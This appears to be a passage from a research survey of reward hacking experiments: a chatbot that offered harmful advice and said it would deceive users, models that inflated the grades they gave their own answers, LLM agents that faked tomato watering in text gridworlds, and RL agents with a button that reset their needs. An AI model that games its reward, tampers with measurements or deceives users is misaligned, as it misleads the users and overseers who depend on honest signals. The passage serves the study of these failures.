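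The researchers asked a trained version of the chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it also often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for their own benefit. This is weak evidence that the chatbot planned to manipulate people, because it hadn't written out its reasoning during training, the researchers used what they call a very extreme prompt to get detailed answers, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its reply. The training procedure would have reinforced any highly rated reply, whether or not the chatbot expected the rating. Training also covered only one or two exchanges at a time. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly.

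### Models that grade their own answers

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had models assign their own rewards, without even a simulated user in between. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under three conditions, using three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review is positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

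- *Control*: the model answers, and an external score sets its reward.
- *Honest*: the model also grades its answer from 0 to 1, but the external score still sets the reward.
- *Selfgrade*: the model's own grade is the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use identical prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward. On summarisation, the average grade exceeded the average external score by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20.

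In the Honest condition, the models overrated their summaries by 0.55 even though they gained nothing by it. Some of that gap may come from the external score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary and so undervalues good summaries that are worded differently. The remaining 0.37 is the better estimate of the effect of controlling the reward. On the film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

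Africa and Ting also prove a simple result about ideal agents. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, some action always produces a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and no honest action can earn more than $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. The manipulating action is better than any honest one by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, even if the agent acts optimally from then on. The hedonistic agent sets its utility function to a constant 1 for the same reason.

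This result predicts high grades but not bad answers. A model can give a grade of 1 to its best answer as easily as to nonsense, and in the Selfgrade condition it earns the same reward for both. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But correctness earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that training did not remove an ability the model already had.

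Of these experiments, the self-grading one comes closest to an agent influencing its reward model. The same network produces the answer and the grade, so training it on either can change the other. The model can learn to give high grades without foreseeing their effect, because the algorithm makes a high grade more likely when a high reward follows it. Africa and Ting worry that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether its developers deploy it. That would require planning, which their experiment doesn't test.

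### Changing what the reward function reads

An agent can also leave its reward function intact and corrupt the function's input, for example by taping a fake diamond to its camera. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can use a bucket that makes them all look watered. The observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, and a hidden score depends on how many the agent has really watered.

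| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The gaps for the first three models are consistent with the models using the bucket, but they don't show that the models meant to deceive the reward function. The researchers didn't train the models on this reward, and the prompts didn't mention the goal or how the reward worked. The highest possible observed reward is about 55, so even GPT-5-mini used the bucket far less than it could have. Another of Çağatan and Zhao's environments gives a good reason for caution about inferring intent. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent safety score there for not avoiding a tile that could shut it down, but it had walked onto the tile because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

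Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a setting where one can calculate the value of tampering. In the main task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. To encourage this, it has three "needs", for exploring, grasping an object and opening a door. Each starts at 0.5 and grows over time, and the matching event reduces it. The agent's drive is $D = h_1^2 + h_2^2 + h_3^2$, where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the needs, and its reward at each step is the decrease in $D$. Some agents also had a button that set all three needs to zero.

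The button changes the numbers that the reward function reads, but it can't produce unlimited reward. Over a run of $T$ steps, the rewards for reducing the drive add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75,$$

since the drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and can't fall below zero. An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75 in total. Reaching the goal adds a reward of up to 1. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found that an agent that presses the button once or twice and also reaches the goal gets a discounted return of at least 1.46. An ideal planner would tamper a little and finish the task.

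The trained agents did much worse with the button. They learned the main task in 71 of 80 training runs without it but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the button and in 0 of 20 with it. In the main setting, even agents with no reward for reducing needs did better than agents with the button, succeeding in 11 of 20 runs compared with 1 of 20.

These agents' choices stayed close to random. In the main setting they pressed the button on 6% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance, so it would be misleading to say they had learned to tamper. But they still pressed it often enough to sharply reduce the reward for useful actions. Needs in this setting grow by 1/160 per step, so about 16 steps after a press, each has reached only 0.1. Picking up the key then gives a reward of roughly $0.1^2 = 0.01$, compared with at least 0.25 early in a run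 without the button. The smaller reward can't fully explain the agents' failures to learn the task, because agents with no such reward at all learned it more often.

A penalty of 0.1 per press restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. Metoyer had predicted that agents would still fail with the 0.1 penalty. The experiments didn't support 9 of the 23 registered hypotheses, including this one.

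### How far trained systems are from ideal planners

Metoyer's agents didn't find the best policy, but the Q-learning agent in the parental gridworld did. Its world was small enough for it to try every action in every situation many times. A theorem about optimal behaviour is more reliable for a system that can explore this thoroughly than for a large network that sees only a small fraction of its options. Such a theorem can predict too much tampering or too little. Uesato and colleagues' approval agents gained nothing by seeking out registers, yet some still tampered with those they came across.

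The experiments also leave out much of the learning described in the theory. None of these systems kept probabilities for several candidate goals and then scored a whole run by the goal it ended up with. Williams and colleagues' chatbot came closest to online learning, because every round of training used ratings of its latest behaviour. But a reply earned no reward for making users more generous in later rounds. The simulated users also rated replies the same way in every round, so the chatbot could not lastingly change how they rated.

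The distinctive predictions of the theory therefore remain untested in large networks. A direct test would give a network several possible goals and score it at the end by whichever goal the answers to its own questions selected. The test would show whether the network avoids an unwelcome answer, or accepts a result that is worse under every candidate goal in order to be scored on an easier one, as the gridworld agent did. A test of the remedies would also have to include situations the network hadn't met in training. Decoupled approval guarantees that the average training update points in the right direction, but Uesato and colleagues leave open how a network trained this way would generalise.
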